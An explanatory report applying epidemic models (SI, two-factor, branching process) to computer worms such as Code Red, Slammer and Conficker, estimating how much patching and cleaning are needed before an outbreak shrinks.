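# Epidemic models of computer worms, and when patching alone ends an outbreak

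## What is a computer worm, and what would it mean for patching to end one?

A computer worm is malicious software that copies itself from one machine to another with no action by a user. Each infected machine looks for others to infect, so the number of copies can grow much as cases of a contagious disease do, and researchers have used the mathematics of epidemics to describe it. The usual defence is a patch, a correction to the software that closes the weakness the worm uses to get in. Whether patches can end an outbreak while the person who started it remains free depends partly on how fast the worm spreads and defenders respond, and partly on what counts as ending it.

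The name "worm" comes from John Brunner's 1975 novel *The Shockwave Rider*, in which "tapeworm" programs moved between computers. Researchers at Xerox PARC, a laboratory in California, borrowed the word for programs they built to do useful work across several machines, as Spafford recounts in *The Internet Worm Incident* (1991). A virus, in the strict sense, attaches itself to another program and runs only when that program does. *A Taxonomy of Computer Worms* (Weaver, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) notes that viruses tend to spread more slowly than worms because they wait for a user to do something, but that the line between viruses and worms is not sharp. A worm's operator is the person or group that released it and may still control it.

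The first worm to cause general alarm appeared on the evening of 2 November 1988, and a court later convicted Robert T. Morris, a Cornell graduate student, of releasing it. The audit office of the US Congress, GAO (1989), cited an estimate that it infected up to 6,000 of the internet's roughly 60,000 computers; Spafford put the share below 5%. Between 1991 and 1993, researchers at IBM built the first epidemic models of computer infection, mainly for diskette viruses, and checked them against incident records from several hundred thousand PCs. Looking back on that work in *Computer Viruses*, White, Kephart and Chess (1995) wrote that diskette viruses took months or years to become common, while the few network outbreaks so far had come and gone within days, though this need not always be so. Code Red and Nimda followed in 2001, Slammer and Blaster in 2003, Sasser in 2004 and Conficker in 2008.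 ICANN (2010), the body that coordinates internet names, judged that Conficker soon became as notorious as its predecessors. In May 2017 WannaCry, a worm that encrypted files and demanded a ransom, spread through a Windows flaw that Microsoft had patched two months earlier.

### How a worm finds its next machine

Most of these worms found their targets by scanning, which means trying one internet address after another to see whether a vulnerable machine answers. Code Red picked its addresses at random. The internet's older numbering scheme has about 4.3 billion of them, and nearly all lead to nothing the worm can use. Zou, Gong and Towsley (2002), in *Code Red Worm Propagation Modeling and Analysis*, worked out what that meant for Code Red, which attacked a type of Microsoft web server. If fewer than 2 million such servers were online, a copy of the worm needed more than 2,000 tries on average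 to hit one. With fewer than 1 million, it needed more than 4,000. (Hitting a server was not enough, since the server also had to have the flaw, so the real figures were higher.)

Halving the number of targets therefore doubles the number of tries a worm needs, on average, for each new infection. A worm's vulnerable pool is the set of machines it could still infect at a given moment. Weaver and colleagues state that a scanning worm's spread rate is proportional to the size of this pool. Patching a healthy machine protects its owner and also slows the worm's spread to other machines, because more of the worm's tries fail.

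Random scanning is also easy to see from outside, because a copy of the worm eventually tries addresses that nobody uses. Researchers monitor blocks of these addresses, called network telescopes. Aben (2009), in *Conficker/Conflicker/Downadup as seen from the UCSD Network Telescope*, counted at most 3,222 sources an hour probing the relevant Windows service in the weeks before 21 November 2008, and 114,911 between 5 and 6 pm UTC on that day. A telescope detects little activity from a worm that chooses its targets some other way.

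### Holes, patches and the gap between them

A software vulnerability is a mistake in a program that lets an outsider make the machine do things its owner never allowed. The vendor repairs the mistake and issues the repaired code as a patch. From here on, patching means closing the hole a worm uses, so that the machine can no longer catch the worm through that hole. The machine may still catch it another way. During the 1988 outbreak, staff at Purdue University found that machines with the first available patch were catching the worm again, because the patch covered only one of its ways in.

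For many worms, the patch was available before the worm appeared. On 23 October 2008, Microsoft (2008) published the fix for the hole that Conficker later used and warned that attackers might build a "wormable exploit" for it. Conficker appeared 29 days later, on 21 November. Code Red's hole became public on 18 June 2001, and the worm's first version appeared on 13 July.

A worm can follow a patch because anyone can study the correction and work back to the flaw. In Help Net Security's *Conficker*, a former Microsoft manager who helped to coordinate the response argued that the patch allowed many more attackers to do this. That is probably only part of the explanation for Conficker, because some attackers already knew of the flaw. The Rendon Group's *Conficker Working Group* (2011), a study for the US Department of Homeland Security, cites a report of other malware using it on a South Korean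 computer as early as 20 August 2008, two months before the patch. Microsoft issued the patch outside its monthly schedule because attack code was already in circulation.

The rest of the explanation concerns the owners of machines. A worm needs unpatched machines, and many remain after a patch is published. The security firm Qualys estimated that 30% of Windows computers still lacked the Conficker patch in January 2009, and according to the Rendon Group, millions of counterfeit copies of Windows had no access to it. Phillip Porras, who analysed the worm at the research institute SRI, wrote in a 2009 column in Communications of the ACM that some security-conscious organisations delay patches because they fear an update will break something. Twenty years earlier, GAO had blamed neglect and lack of expertise. Weaver and colleagues wrote in 2003 that the scanning worms seen so far had used either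 known, largely patched holes or very small groups of machines, but the same paper warned that the time between the news of a hole and a worm that uses it could shrink to almost nothing.

### Susceptible, infected, removed

Epidemic models sort a population into groups and track how its members move between them. In a worm model, susceptible machines can catch the worm, infected machines carry it and pass it on, and removed machines can neither catch it nor spread it. Zou and colleagues count a machine as removed whether or not it was ever infected, so the group includes both a server patched in time and one disinfected and patched after the worm reached it.

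In Kermack and McKendrick's standard model of a human epidemic, people enter the removed group only by recovering or dying after infection. Zou and colleagues objected that this does not fit computers, because owners also patch healthy machines during an outbreak, which protects them from the worm. The IBM models had no removed group at all. A PC that somebody had cleaned went straight back among the uninfected and could catch the same virus from the next diskette. That was reasonable for infections that relied on shared disks, with no single hole to close. For a worm, it is too pessimistic if owners patch while they clean, and about right if they don't. Rebooting a server, for example, cleared Code Red but left the server vulnerable to reinfection.

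### Three kinds of defence, and what "patching alone" covers

News reports tend to run together several things that defenders do. In the terms of the epidemic models they have quite different effects.

| What defenders do | Machine before | Machine after |
|---|---|---|
| Patch a machine the worm has not reached | susceptible | removed |
| Clean an infected machine, leave the hole open | infected | susceptible |
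| Clean an infected machine and patch it | infected | removed |
| Patch an infected machine, leave the worm running | infected | infected |
| Arrest the operator | any group | same group |

Cleaning means removing the worm from an infected machine by reboot, disinfection, disconnection or replacement. Patching an infected machine closes the hole the worm came through but leaves the worm running and scanning. Infected machines can also be the hardest to repair by ordinary means. Porras described how Conficker disabled security products and interfered with updates on the machines it infected, so automatic updates, which protected healthy machines, could fail on the infected ones.

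Pursuing the operator means identifying and arresting whoever released the worm, or cutting them off from the infected machines. This is separate from repairing the machines, as Conficker shows. Microsoft offered a bounty for those responsible, and the Conficker Working Group, a coalition of companies and researchers, blocked the domain names the worm used to seek new instructions. Members told the Rendon Group that their biggest success was keeping the author from taking control and their biggest failure was not cleaning up the infected computers. *Conficker Working Group identifies successes and failures*, published by iTnews, listed another key failure, that nobody had named the author.

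An arrest would not by itself have ended the Conficker outbreak, because the worm's copies kept scanning without orders from anyone. The Morris worm is an even clearer case because, as Spafford noted, the program had no mechanism to halt its own spread. A *New York Times* reporter told him the author's name on the evening of 4 November 1988, about four hours after the final set of patches had gone out, when the name could help prosecutors but not system administrators.

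An operator who is still at large can undermine patching by changing the worm. Porras pointed out that Conficker's authors could send any new method of infection to every current victim through the worm's own update channel. Every machine vulnerable to the new method would then join the pool of susceptible machines, including many whose owners had patched the old hole. Anyone who relies on patching without pursuing the operator is therefore assuming that he has lost control of the worm, has lost interest in it or has no second hole to exploit.

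In this report, "patching alone" means patching and cleaning machines, without pursuing the worm's operator. This stretches the word "patching", but the two belong together because owners can do both on their own machines, without knowing who wrote the worm and without help from police or internet registries. The phrase excludes filters that block a worm's traffic on the network, because they keep the worm from reaching a machine but leave the machine as vulnerable as before.

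### When is an outbreak over?

People say that an outbreak has ended when it stops growing, when the number of infected machines falls, or when the last copy of the worm disappears. These events can be far apart in time, and an outbreak can stop growing without either of the other two ever happening.

Growth stops when new infections no longer outnumber cleanings. This can happen because defenders are succeeding or because the worm has run out of easy targets. In the IBM group's simulations of 100 machines, the outcome depended on the balance between the rate at which an infected machine infects others and the rate at which owners find and clean infections. When the infection rate was five times the cleaning rate, the virus spread and then levelled off, with new cases replacing the cleaned ones. Epidemiologists call an infection that persists in this way endemic. When the infection rate was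 10% below the cleaning rate, the virus infected a few machines and died out. Kephart and White (1993), in *Measuring and modeling computer virus prevalence*, thought that many real viruses were below the threshold for becoming endemic, which would help to explain why so few of them turned up in incidents. Conficker was above it. In July 2009 the count for its first two versions held steady at 5 to 5.5 million internet addresses, so the worm had stopped growing but was still widespread.

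The Morris worm outbreak ended in about a month. GAO reported that most sites were free of the worm after two days, and network traffic was near normal by 8 November. Monitors still recorded infection attempts from stray copies until early December. Some copies may have survived longer, since a machine disconnected from the network would have made no attempts for a monitor to record. Some sites had still not reconnected more than three weeks after the outbreak.

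A shrinking worm population is the most useful of the three tests for judging patches. A halt in growth is too weak a test, because growth also stops when the worm has run out of computers to infect. The disappearance of the last copy is too strict, because one forgotten computer can still hold a copy, and in practice nobody can check that every copy is gone.

Outbreaks can also end for reasons other than patching or antivirus software. Code Red stopped spreading at midnight UTC at the start of 20 July 2001 because its author had programmed it to, and Zou and colleagues estimate that a large share of its targets were still uninfected. White and colleagues, who made antivirus software themselves, concluded that it was not the main reason for the worldwide decline of the diskette viruses of the early 1990s. Many file-infecting viruses faded because Windows often would not start on an infected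 computer, so users got rid of the infection whether or not they knew it was there.

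## How well did simple epidemic models describe Code Red and Slammer?

Code Red infected most of its victims on a single day, 19 July 2001. Slammer, a worm that attacked Microsoft database software, did so within minutes on 25 January 2003. Researchers were recording traffic on both days, which provides data for testing the simplest epidemic model of a worm, the SI model. In this model, a machine is either susceptible or infected, and an infected machine stays infected.

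### The SI equation

Suppose N machines are vulnerable to a worm, and let i be the share of them that carry it at time t. The spread rate k is the number of machines that one infected machine infects per unit of time when every other machine is still susceptible. As the outbreak grows, some of the worm's hits land on machines that already carry it, and only the share 1 − i land on susceptible ones. An infected machine then causes k(1 − i) new infections per unit of time. There are N·i infected machines, so together they add N·i·k·(1 − i)·dt infections in a short interval dt. Dividing by N and dt gives the SI equation:

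di/dt = k · i · (1 − i)

The factor i speeds growth up as copies accumulate, and the factor 1 − i slows it down as targets run out. The solution is an S-shaped curve,

i(t) = e^(k(t − T)) / (1 + e^(k(t − T)))

where T is the moment at which half of the machines carry the worm. Long before T, growth is almost exponential. New infections come fastest at T itself, and afterwards the curve flattens towards 1, where every vulnerable machine is infected.

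While i is small, 1 − i is close to 1, so the number of infected machines doubles every ln 2 / k. For Code Red, k was about 1.8 per hour, which gives a doubling time of about 23 minutes. At that rate, the infected share rises from 10% to 90% in about two and a half hours. A worm that starts on one machine out of 360,000 reaches half of them in about seven hours.

For a worm that scans at random, Chen, Gao and Kwiat's *Modeling the Spread of Active Worms* gives k as the number of addresses an infected machine tries per unit of time, multiplied by N and divided by 2^32, the total number of addresses. A smaller N therefore lengthens the doubling time from the start of the outbreak.

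### Code Red on 19 July 2001

Version 2 of Code Red, which caused the outbreak, began to spread at about 10:00 UTC. In *Code-Red*, Moore, Shannon and claffy tracked it using a network telescope that covered 1/256 of all internet addresses and data from two class B networks (65,536 addresses each). They counted a machine as infected once it had sent at least two connection attempts to addresses where no machine existed.

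By midnight they had counted 359,104 infected addresses in under 14 hours, with a peak of more than 2,000 new ones a minute. The count is a lower bound, because the monitors received only a sample of the worm's infection attempts. The data are also worse after 16:30 UTC, when a campus router began filtering the worm's traffic to relieve congestion. This cut off the main monitor, and the researchers fell back on sampled records from that router.

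Two other observers, Dave Goldsmith and Ken Eichman, each kept hourly counts at a class B network. In *How to 0wn the Internet in Your Spare Time*, Staniford, Paxson and Weaver fitted the SI equation to Eichman's counts. They used the number of scans because the number of distinct sources recorded at a small network lags behind the number of infected machines. At six tries a second, an infected machine hits a class B network only about once every three hours. It hits a network 256 times as large about once every 43 seconds. Chen and colleagues concluded that a telescope of that size is enough to follow a worm accurately.

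Staniford and colleagues held N fixed, which ignores patching during the outbreak and machines that people switch off at night, and they gave every infected machine the same k regardless of hardware or connection. Despite these drastic simplifications, k = 1.8 per hour and T = 16:54 UTC reproduced the rise in scans well. The two values are also consistent, because k = 1.8 puts T about seven hours after the start, which is 17:00 if the worm started spreading at about 10:00. Moore and colleagues matched their own host counts with k = 1.6 and a pool of 360,000, and found exponential growth between 11:00 and 16:30. With those values the SI model predicts a peak of 2,400 new infections a minute, not far above what they recorded before the main monitor dropped out.

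A harder test is whether k can be calculated from how fast each copy of the worm scanned. The simulation study *Characterizing Internet Worm Infection Structure* (2010) used 360,000 vulnerable machines and 358 scans a minute, which gives almost exactly the fitted k of 1.8. The match is so close that the scan rate was probably calculated from the fitted k, in which case it confirms nothing. Two other estimates of the scan rate are more independent. According to Zou and colleagues, each copy ran 99 searches in parallel and gave up on an address that didn't respond after 21 seconds, so it tried at least 4.7 addresses a second. At that rate, k is about 1.4. Moore and colleagues observed roughly 11 probes a second, which gives 3.3. The fitted value lies between the two, so the simple model predicts the speed of Code Red to within a factor of about two without any fitting.

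Code Red's first version never infected many machines because its scanning wasn't properly random. It was nearly the same program as the later version, but a mistake in its random number generator made every copy work through the same lists of addresses, so new copies mostly repeated the attempts of old ones. Staniford and colleagues describe its growth as linear.

### Where the fit failed

In the SI model, infected machines never stop scanning, so the total number of scans can level off but cannot fall. Goldsmith's and Eichman's counts did fall, from 20:00 UTC until the worm shut itself off at midnight. Staniford and colleagues had fitted data only up to 21:00 UTC, which included little of the decline. They concluded from the levelling-off that the worm had already found most of the servers it was going to find, and their curve has about 98% of the pool infected at 19:00 UTC.

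Zou and colleagues disagreed, estimating that Code Red had infected roughly 60% of its targets by 19:00 UTC. If so, something other than a shortage of machines to infect was slowing the worm. If it had instead reached nearly every target by early evening, it slowed because it ran out of machines, and defenders' efforts that day made little difference.

Zou and colleagues proposed two causes. The first was that owners and network operators cleaned, patched, filtered and disconnected machines during the day. The second was congestion. Hundreds of thousands of machines were sending small packets to random addresses, many of which routers seldom or never handle, and one major router vendor reported that some of its equipment ran out of memory and restarted. Slower networks reduced the number of infection attempts each infected machine could make, which lowered k.

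Owners had probably repaired or disconnected well under 150,000 infected machines by midnight. As evidence of the owners' response, Zou and colleagues cite the more than 150,000 of about 350,000 infected machines that had gone silent before then. But the data come from Moore and colleagues, who report that most machines stopped probing in the last hour before midnight and attribute the large rise in machines going silent to the worm's programmed stop. Because the records were sampled, a machine's last recorded probe could also have come well before it stopped probing.

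### The two-factor model

The two-factor model includes both causes in its equations. Let s be the share of machines still susceptible, i the share infected, r the share owners have removed after infection, and q the share removed before infection. The spread, cleaning and patching rates are k, γ and μ, and two of them now change over time.

| Equation | Meaning |
|---|---|
| s + i + r + q = 1 | every machine is in one of the four groups |
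| di/dt = k(t)·s·i − γ·i | new infections minus removals of infected machines |
| dr/dt = γ·i | owners remove a constant share of infected machines per unit of time |
| dq/dt = μ(t)·s | owners remove susceptible machines |
| μ(t) = m·(i + r) | patching speeds up with the number of machines the worm has ever reached |
| k(t) = k₀·(1 − i)^η | the spread rate falls as more machines scan at once |

Under the rule for μ(t), awareness of the worm spreads like an epidemic. Few people patch at first because hardly anyone knows about the worm. Patching speeds up as the news spreads, then slows when few susceptible machines remain. The exponent η sets how strongly congestion slows the worm. If γ, m and η are all zero, the model reduces to the SI equation.

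Zou and colleagues solved the equations for a million machines, one of them infected at the start, with k₀ = 0.8, γ = 0.05, m = 0.06 and η = 3 per unit of model time. With these values, congestion slows the worm sharply. The spread rate falls to about a third of its starting value when 30% of machines are infected at once, and to an eighth at 50%. Patching has a weaker effect, since even after the worm has reached half of all machines, owners patch only 3% of the remaining susceptible ones per unit of time.

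The number of infected machines peaks when k(t)·s falls to γ, because machines then leave the infected group as fast as new ones join it. In this solution the peak comes at time 29, and the later decline follows the fall in Code Red's active sources quite closely.

The team also ran a simulation with each cause switched on and off. With both on, growth slowed once the worm had reached about half the population, and the resulting curve was closer to the observed one than the simple model's was. Across 100 runs, the highest and lowest curves never differed by more than 0.227% of the population. Chance has very little effect on an outbreak this large, so a deterministic equation can describe it.

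The better fit is weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because Zou and colleagues acknowledge choosing the parameters to match the data, and their model has more parameters to adjust than the SI model. The model also matches the data only in shape, since it uses a round population of one million and the telescope counted 359,000 infected addresses.

The end of the workday is a third possible cause. Kolesnichenko, Haverkort and colleagues note in *Fitting a Code-Red Virus Spread Model* (2016) that many infected machines were office desktops. Moore and colleagues found that the number of infected machines in August rose sharply at about 8 am local time and fell in the afternoon and evening, as people shut down their computers to go home. In July, 44% of infected addresses were in the United States, and the scans began to fall at 20:00 UTC, which was 4 pm on the US east coast.

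The two-factor model does not account for machines that people switch off overnight. It would count them as removed and immune, although they would come back the next morning clean and still vulnerable. Some of the decline that the model attributes to defence may have come from people shutting down their computers at the end of the working day. Congestion and repair probably did slow the worm, but the data from one evening cannot separate these effects, and the 60% figure depends on how much each contributed.

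### Slammer

Slammer is a cleaner case, because it spread too fast for anyone to respond. It appeared just before 05:30 UTC on 25 January 2003, exploiting a hole for which Microsoft had already issued a patch. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) report in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable machines within ten minutes. Their monitors recorded 74,856 infected addresses in the first half hour. This count is again a lower bound, because a flaw in the worm's random number generator kept some copies from ever trying a monitored address.

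The SI model described Slammer's first minute well, but the worm's doubling time is less certain than the literature suggests. *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* (Moore, Paxson and colleagues, 2003) gives a doubling time of 8.5 (±1) seconds and a spread rate of 7 (±1) infections a minute, and treats the two as equivalent. In the SI model, however, 7 infections a minute means doubling every 6 seconds, and in 8.5 seconds the worm would grow roughly 2.7-fold. The same error seems to explain the paper's 37-minute doubling time for Code Red, which is 1/k for k = 1.6 per hour. The actual doubling time at that rate would be 26 minutes.

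The scan rate provides a check on the doubling time. Early in the outbreak, an infected machine sent about 4,000 scans a second on average. With 75,000 vulnerable machines, that makes k about 4.2 a minute and the doubling time about 10 seconds. The true pool was larger than 75,000, so the doubling time was somewhat shorter. A range of six to ten seconds covers all of these estimates, and anywhere in that range Slammer spread more than a hundred times as fast as Code Red.

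The difference arose because a copy of Code Red had to open a connection and wait for an answer before it could do anything else, so it spent most of its time waiting. Slammer fitted into a single small packet and needed no reply, so an infected machine could send copies as fast as its connection allowed. The highest directly observed rate was 26,000 scans a second from one machine.

This speed soon broke the assumption of a constant k. After about three minutes the worm's copies were sending more than 55 million scans a second, and then the total levelled off abruptly. If all 75,000 machines had kept up the early average of 4,000 scans a second, the total would have been 300 million. The observed peak was only about 730 per machine. Networks were full, and some had shut down under the load. In a 2004 post to a mailing list for network operators, Vern Paxson explained that a single infected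 machine could often fill the link between its site and the internet, so further infections behind that link did not increase the worm's scanning.

Once total scanning is capped at 55 million tries a second, each address receives a try every 78 seconds on average, however many machines carry the worm. The share of vulnerable machines still uninfected then halves about every 54 seconds and falls to a tenth within three minutes. Adding the three minutes before the cap gives 90% infection after about six minutes, consistent with the published figure of more than 90% within ten.

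Human action cannot have caused the slowdown. Many sites began to block Slammer's traffic within the hour, but by then the worm had infected almost every susceptible machine. Slammer is therefore good evidence that congestion alone can slow a worm's spread, whereas congestion was only one of several plausible causes of Code Red's slowdown. Slammer also suggests that the two-factor formula for k(t) does not apply to every worm, because the formula lowers the spread rate smoothly as infections rise, while Slammer hit something closer to a fixed limit.

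### What the early curve settles and what it leaves open

k can be estimated quite well from the early part of an outbreak. The two estimates for Code Red, 1.8 and 1.6, are close even though they came from different monitors and different kinds of count. Before anybody had taken the code apart, the early growth pattern also supported suspicions on mailing lists that a second version of the worm was spreading.

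The rise in infections gives much less information about the size of the pool of vulnerable machines, because exponential growth looks the same whether the worm has 400,000 targets or 4 million. Kolesnichenko and colleagues fitted a model with patching to the July data up to 16:20 UTC, trying starting pools from 500,000 to 6 million. The error was 1.6% at 6 million and 0.2% at 2 million or fewer. They chose 2 million but said they did not know whether their parameters were correct. With a pool that large, the day's 359,000 infections would be 18% of the targets. The two-factor model puts the infected share at 60% and the SI fit puts it at 98%, both at 19:00 UTC, though all three models describe the rise well.

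Newer methods have not resolved this. Pappu, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Malware Propagation Dynamics through Scientific Machine Learning*, combined a growth equation with a small neural network and trained it on Code Red data. The neural network learned a correction that slowed the predicted growth, which they interpret as the effect of network saturation and security responses, much like the two factors in the 2002 model. The combined model cut the prediction error by 44%. Kumar, Ghosh and Kumar (2026), in *E-UDE*, added separate equations for the defenders' response and for congestion, and reduced the error further. In their tests, the classical equation followed the shape of the data (a correlation of 0.95), but its values were far off.

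Both teams, however, feed the observed infection data into their equations, so at every moment the model receives the value it is supposed to predict. The close fits are therefore weak evidence about why the worm slowed. Slammer is better evidence because its timing rules out one of the explanations.

A curve fitted to Code Red's spread could not have predicted how the worm's first day would end. The worm checked the date on each machine's clock, spread only from the 1st to the 19th of the month, and then switched to attacking a White House web address. Zou and colleagues accept that models like theirs cannot predict such a stop, or the worm's return on 1 August, and that only an analysis of the code can. That analysis was possible in time because two researchers at the firm eEye Digital Security began analyzing the first version on 13 July, six days before the outbreak, and the second version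 kept the same date check.

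## How far must the pool of vulnerable machines shrink before a worm dies out?

How far the pool must shrink depends mainly on how quickly owners clean infected machines. Patching takes targets away from a worm, but infected machines keep scanning until somebody removes it. Without cleaning, patching can stop the outbreak from growing but cannot make it smaller. If owners also clean infected machines, the number infected starts to fall once the vulnerable pool drops below a threshold. For Code Red, that threshold is about 2% of the original pool if owners clean infected machines after a day on average.

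### Patching with no cleaning

In the SI model, a machine leaves the vulnerable pool only when the worm reaches it. Suppose that owners also patch vulnerable machines at a constant rate μ, and that nobody cleans the infected ones. Then

ds/dt = −k·i·s − μ·s

di/dt = k·i·s

Dividing the first equation by the second removes time:

ds/di = −1 − μ/(k·i)

For each machine that the worm infects, owners patch μ/(k·i) others. When few machines carry the worm, i is tiny and patches far outnumber infections. As the worm grows, the ratio turns against the owners. Integrating from the start, when i = i0 and s = 1 − i0, gives

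s = 1 − i − (μ/k)·ln(i/i0)

The outbreak stops growing when no vulnerable machine is left, so s = 0 and i has reached its final value, i∞:

1 − i∞ = (μ/k)·ln(i∞/i0)

The left side is the share of machines that owners patched in time. For Code Red's spread rate of 1.8 per hour and a start of 1 infected machine in 100,000, the equation gives these results:

| Patching rate | Time to patch half the pool if there were no worm | Share infected in the end |
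|---|---|---|
| 1% a day | 69 days | 99.7% |
| 1% an hour | 69 hours | 94% |
| 8.3% an hour | 8 hours | 50% |
| 20% an hour | 3.5 hours | 5% |
| 40% an hour | 1.7 hours | 0.09% |

Patching 1% of the pool a day makes almost no difference to a worm this fast, and halving the outbreak takes about 8% an hour. Beyond that point the returns improve sharply. Doubling the patching rate from 20% to 40% an hour cuts the outbreak from about 5,000 machines in 100,000 to about 90. The reason is clearer when the equation is rearranged:

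i∞ = i0 · e^(k(1 − i∞)/μ)

While the outbreak stays small, 1 − i∞ is close to 1, so the number of infected machines multiplies by about e^(k/μ) before the targets run out. Vojnovic and Ganesh (2005), in *On the Race of Worms, Alerts and Patches*, found the same approximately exponential dependence on the ratio of infection rate to patch rate in a more detailed model, where servers alert one another to the worm and distribute patches to nearby machines. To hold growth to a thousandfold, the average time to patch a machine must be under 6.9/k. That is 3.8 hours for Code Red and about 100 seconds for Slammer, if Slammer's k was about 4.2 a minute.

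These figures assume that owners start patching when the worm starts spreading. If they start about two and a half hours later, when Code Red has reached 1 machine in 1,000, halving the outbreak requires patching 14% an hour instead of 8%. Slow worms are much easier to limit by patching. A hypothetical worm with a spread rate of 0.23 per day doubles about every three days. Patching 1% a day, which has almost no effect on Code Red, limits this worm to just over half of the machines.

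However fast the patching, di/dt in this model is never negative. The infected count rises to i∞ and stays there.

### Patching and cleaning together

Now let owners clean infected machines at rate γ, and let them patch each machine as they clean it, so that it cannot catch the worm again. The equation for s stays the same, and the one for i becomes

di/dt = k·i·s − γ·i = (k·s − γ)·i

The number of infected machines rises while k·s is larger than γ and falls once

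s < γ/k

The value γ/k is the threshold of the Kermack–McKendrick model. As Zou and colleagues point out, no new vulnerable machines appear in that model, so s can only fall. Once s is below γ/k, the number of infected machines never rises again, and if s starts below γ/k, there is no outbreak.

An infected machine infects k·s others per unit of time and carries the worm for 1/γ on average, so it infects k·s/γ machines before its owner cleans it. That number is the reproduction number R, which equals 1 at the threshold s = γ/k.

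| Worm | Spread rate | Average time to cleaning | R when every machine is vulnerable | Pool share below which infections fall | Cleaning time needed if nobody patches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code Red | 1.8 per hour | 1 day | 43 | 2.3% | 33 minutes |
| Slammer | 4.2 per minute | 1 day | about 6,000 | 0.017% | 14 seconds |
| Invented slow worm | 0.23 per day | 30 days | 6.9 | about 14% | 4.3 days |

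The slow worm is easier to stop than Code Red even though its owners take thirty times as long to clean their machines. For Slammer, 0.017% of 75,000 machines is about 12. With daily cleaning, Slammer would therefore keep going until only a dozen vulnerable machines remained on the whole internet. (This ignores congestion, which matters much less when few copies are scanning.)

The threshold is a share of the original pool, so it can be estimated for Code Red even though nobody knows the pool's size well. Because k comes from the outbreak's early growth, the threshold is 2.3% whether the worm had 360,000 targets or 2 million. That share is about 8,300 machines in the first case and 46,000 in the second.

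A worm can also push s below the threshold by infecting the pool itself. Without any patching of healthy machines, the infected share at the peak is

1 − (γ/k)·(1 + ln(k/γ))

This comes to 89% for Code Red with daily cleaning and 58% for the slow worm. The slow worm then infects nearly all of the remaining 14%, because more than half of the machines are still scanning when the decline begins, and it ends up missing about 1 machine in 1,000. A falling infected count is therefore a sign that defenders have won only if patching caused most of the pool's shrinkage.

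Patching can do that work if it is quick enough. While few machines carry the worm, s falls as e^(−μt), and it reaches the threshold after a time of ln(k/γ)/μ. Integrating the growth rate up to that moment gives the factor by which the worm has multiplied:

e^((k − γ − γ·ln(k/γ))/μ)

Suppose the slow worm starts on 1 machine in a pool of 100,000. If owners patch 3% of the pool a day, infections peak after about 64 days at about 80 machines. At 2% a day, they peak after about 97 days at about 750. At 1% a day, the formula gives growth by a factor of more than 500,000, which is more machines than the pool contains, so the worm infects a large part of the pool before patching catches up. The next section covers measurements of how fast owners patch in practice.

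After the peak, the infected count falls at a rate of γ − k·s, which can never exceed the cleaning rate γ, even if owners have patched every healthy machine. If owners take 30 days on average to clean an infected machine, the half-life of the infected population is at least 21 days, and it is 42 days when s is half its threshold value.

### Chance, and a limit on the number of tries

The equations so far treat the number of infected machines as a smooth quantity. That is reasonable for thousands of copies but wrong for one or ten, because a single copy may find no target before somebody reboots its machine. In *Modeling and Automated Containment of Worms*, Sellke, Shroff and Bagchi use a branching process for this early phase. Each infected machine independently infects a random number of others directly, called its offspring.

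Suppose each infected machine tries at most M random addresses before somebody takes it out of action. If V machines are vulnerable, each try hits one with probability V/2^32, so an infected machine has at most M·V/2^32 offspring on average. By a standard theorem on branching processes, its line of descendants is certain to die out if and only if the average number of offspring is at most 1. The limit on M is therefore about 11,900 tries for Code Red (V = 360,000) and about 35,800 for Slammer (V = 120,000).

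This is the threshold from the previous section in another form, because M·V/2^32 is the reproduction number. A copy of Code Red that tries 358 addresses a minute will try 11,900 in 33 minutes, the cleaning time in the table above. Patching nine in ten vulnerable machines lowers V to 36,000, so an infected machine can make ten times as many tries before the worm has a chance of persisting.

A worm that is certain to die out can still infect many machines first. When the reproduction number R is below 1, an outbreak that starts on I0 machines reaches I0/(1 − R) machines on average. With 10 initial infections and M = 10,000, Code Red would reach about 60 machines in all, and Sellke and colleagues calculate a 95% chance that it stays within 150. With M = 11,900, just under the value at which R reaches 1, the average rises to about 3,900. An outbreak with R above 1 can also die out by chance.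 In this model, a worm with an R of 2 has a 20% chance of dying out if it starts on one machine, and less than a one in a million chance if it starts on ten.

Sellke and colleagues proposed a defence based on this limit. A network would count the different addresses each machine contacts over a long period, such as a month, then remove any machine that reaches the limit and check it thoroughly. They looked at 30 days of traffic from 1,645 machines at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory. Of these, 97% contacted fewer than 100 addresses and the busiest contacted about 4,000, so a limit of 5,000 would not have interrupted any of them.

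They tested the scheme against worms only in simulation, with uniformly random scanning and every machine subject to the limit. They also set V to the number of machines Code Red is known to have infected, which they acknowledge is a lower bound. If V was really 2 million, the limit drops to about 2,100 tries, and the laboratory's busiest machine would have exceeded it in ordinary use.

### Cleaned machines that stay unpatched

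The threshold s = γ/k assumes that a cleaned machine never returns to the pool. An owner who reboots a server infected with Code Red but does not patch it breaks this assumption. If every owner does the same and nobody patches anything, s is always 1 − i, and the infected share settles where k·(1 − i) equals γ:

i = 1 − γ/k

With daily cleaning, Code Red would hold 97.7% of its pool indefinitely, and the slow worm would hold about 86%.

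Patching ends an outbreak very slowly if it reaches only machines that happen to be clean. If owners patch 1% of the clean vulnerable machines a day, and are no more likely to patch a machine just after cleaning it than on any other day, the worm quickly reinfects what they clean, and s stays close to γ/k for as long as the outbreak lasts. For Code Red, only 2.3% of the pool is clean at any time, so owners patch 0.023% of the machines a day. At that rate, the outbreak would take more than 11 years to end, and the slow worm's would take about 19 months. If owners instead patch every machine as they clean it, Code Red's infected population halves about every 17 hours once the pool is nearly empty.

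This is the worst case, since an owner who has just removed a worm is probably more likely than others to install the patch. But it shows why removing the worm and installing the patch need to happen together.

A machine can also return to the pool when the malware changes. Lee, Tenneti and Eun (2019), in *Transient Dynamics of Epidemic Spreading and Its Mitigation on Large Networks*, argue that a model in which cleaned machines become vulnerable again suits outbreaks where new variants of a worm keep appearing, while the SIR model suits a single worm. Yang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Distributed interaction between computer virus and patch*, model both kinds of return: reinstalling the system makes an infected machine vulnerable again, and a patched machine loses its protection when a new virus appears that the patch does not stop. They derive mathematical conditions under which the virus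 dies out, the patch dies out, both do, or both persist, but did not test these conditions against an outbreak. Closing one hole also leaves a machine in the pool if the worm has other ways in.

### New machines keep arriving

Even if every owner patches while cleaning, the pool can refill with new machines. Suppose that owners replace a share b of all machines per unit of time and that the new ones arrive unpatched. The equations become

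ds/dt = b − k·i·s − μ·s − b·s

di/dt = k·i·s − γ·i − b·i

Without a worm, the vulnerable share s settles at b/(b + μ), where new arrivals balance patching. The worm persists if this share exceeds the threshold, which is now (γ + b)/k because replacing an infected machine also removes the worm. Otherwise it dies out.

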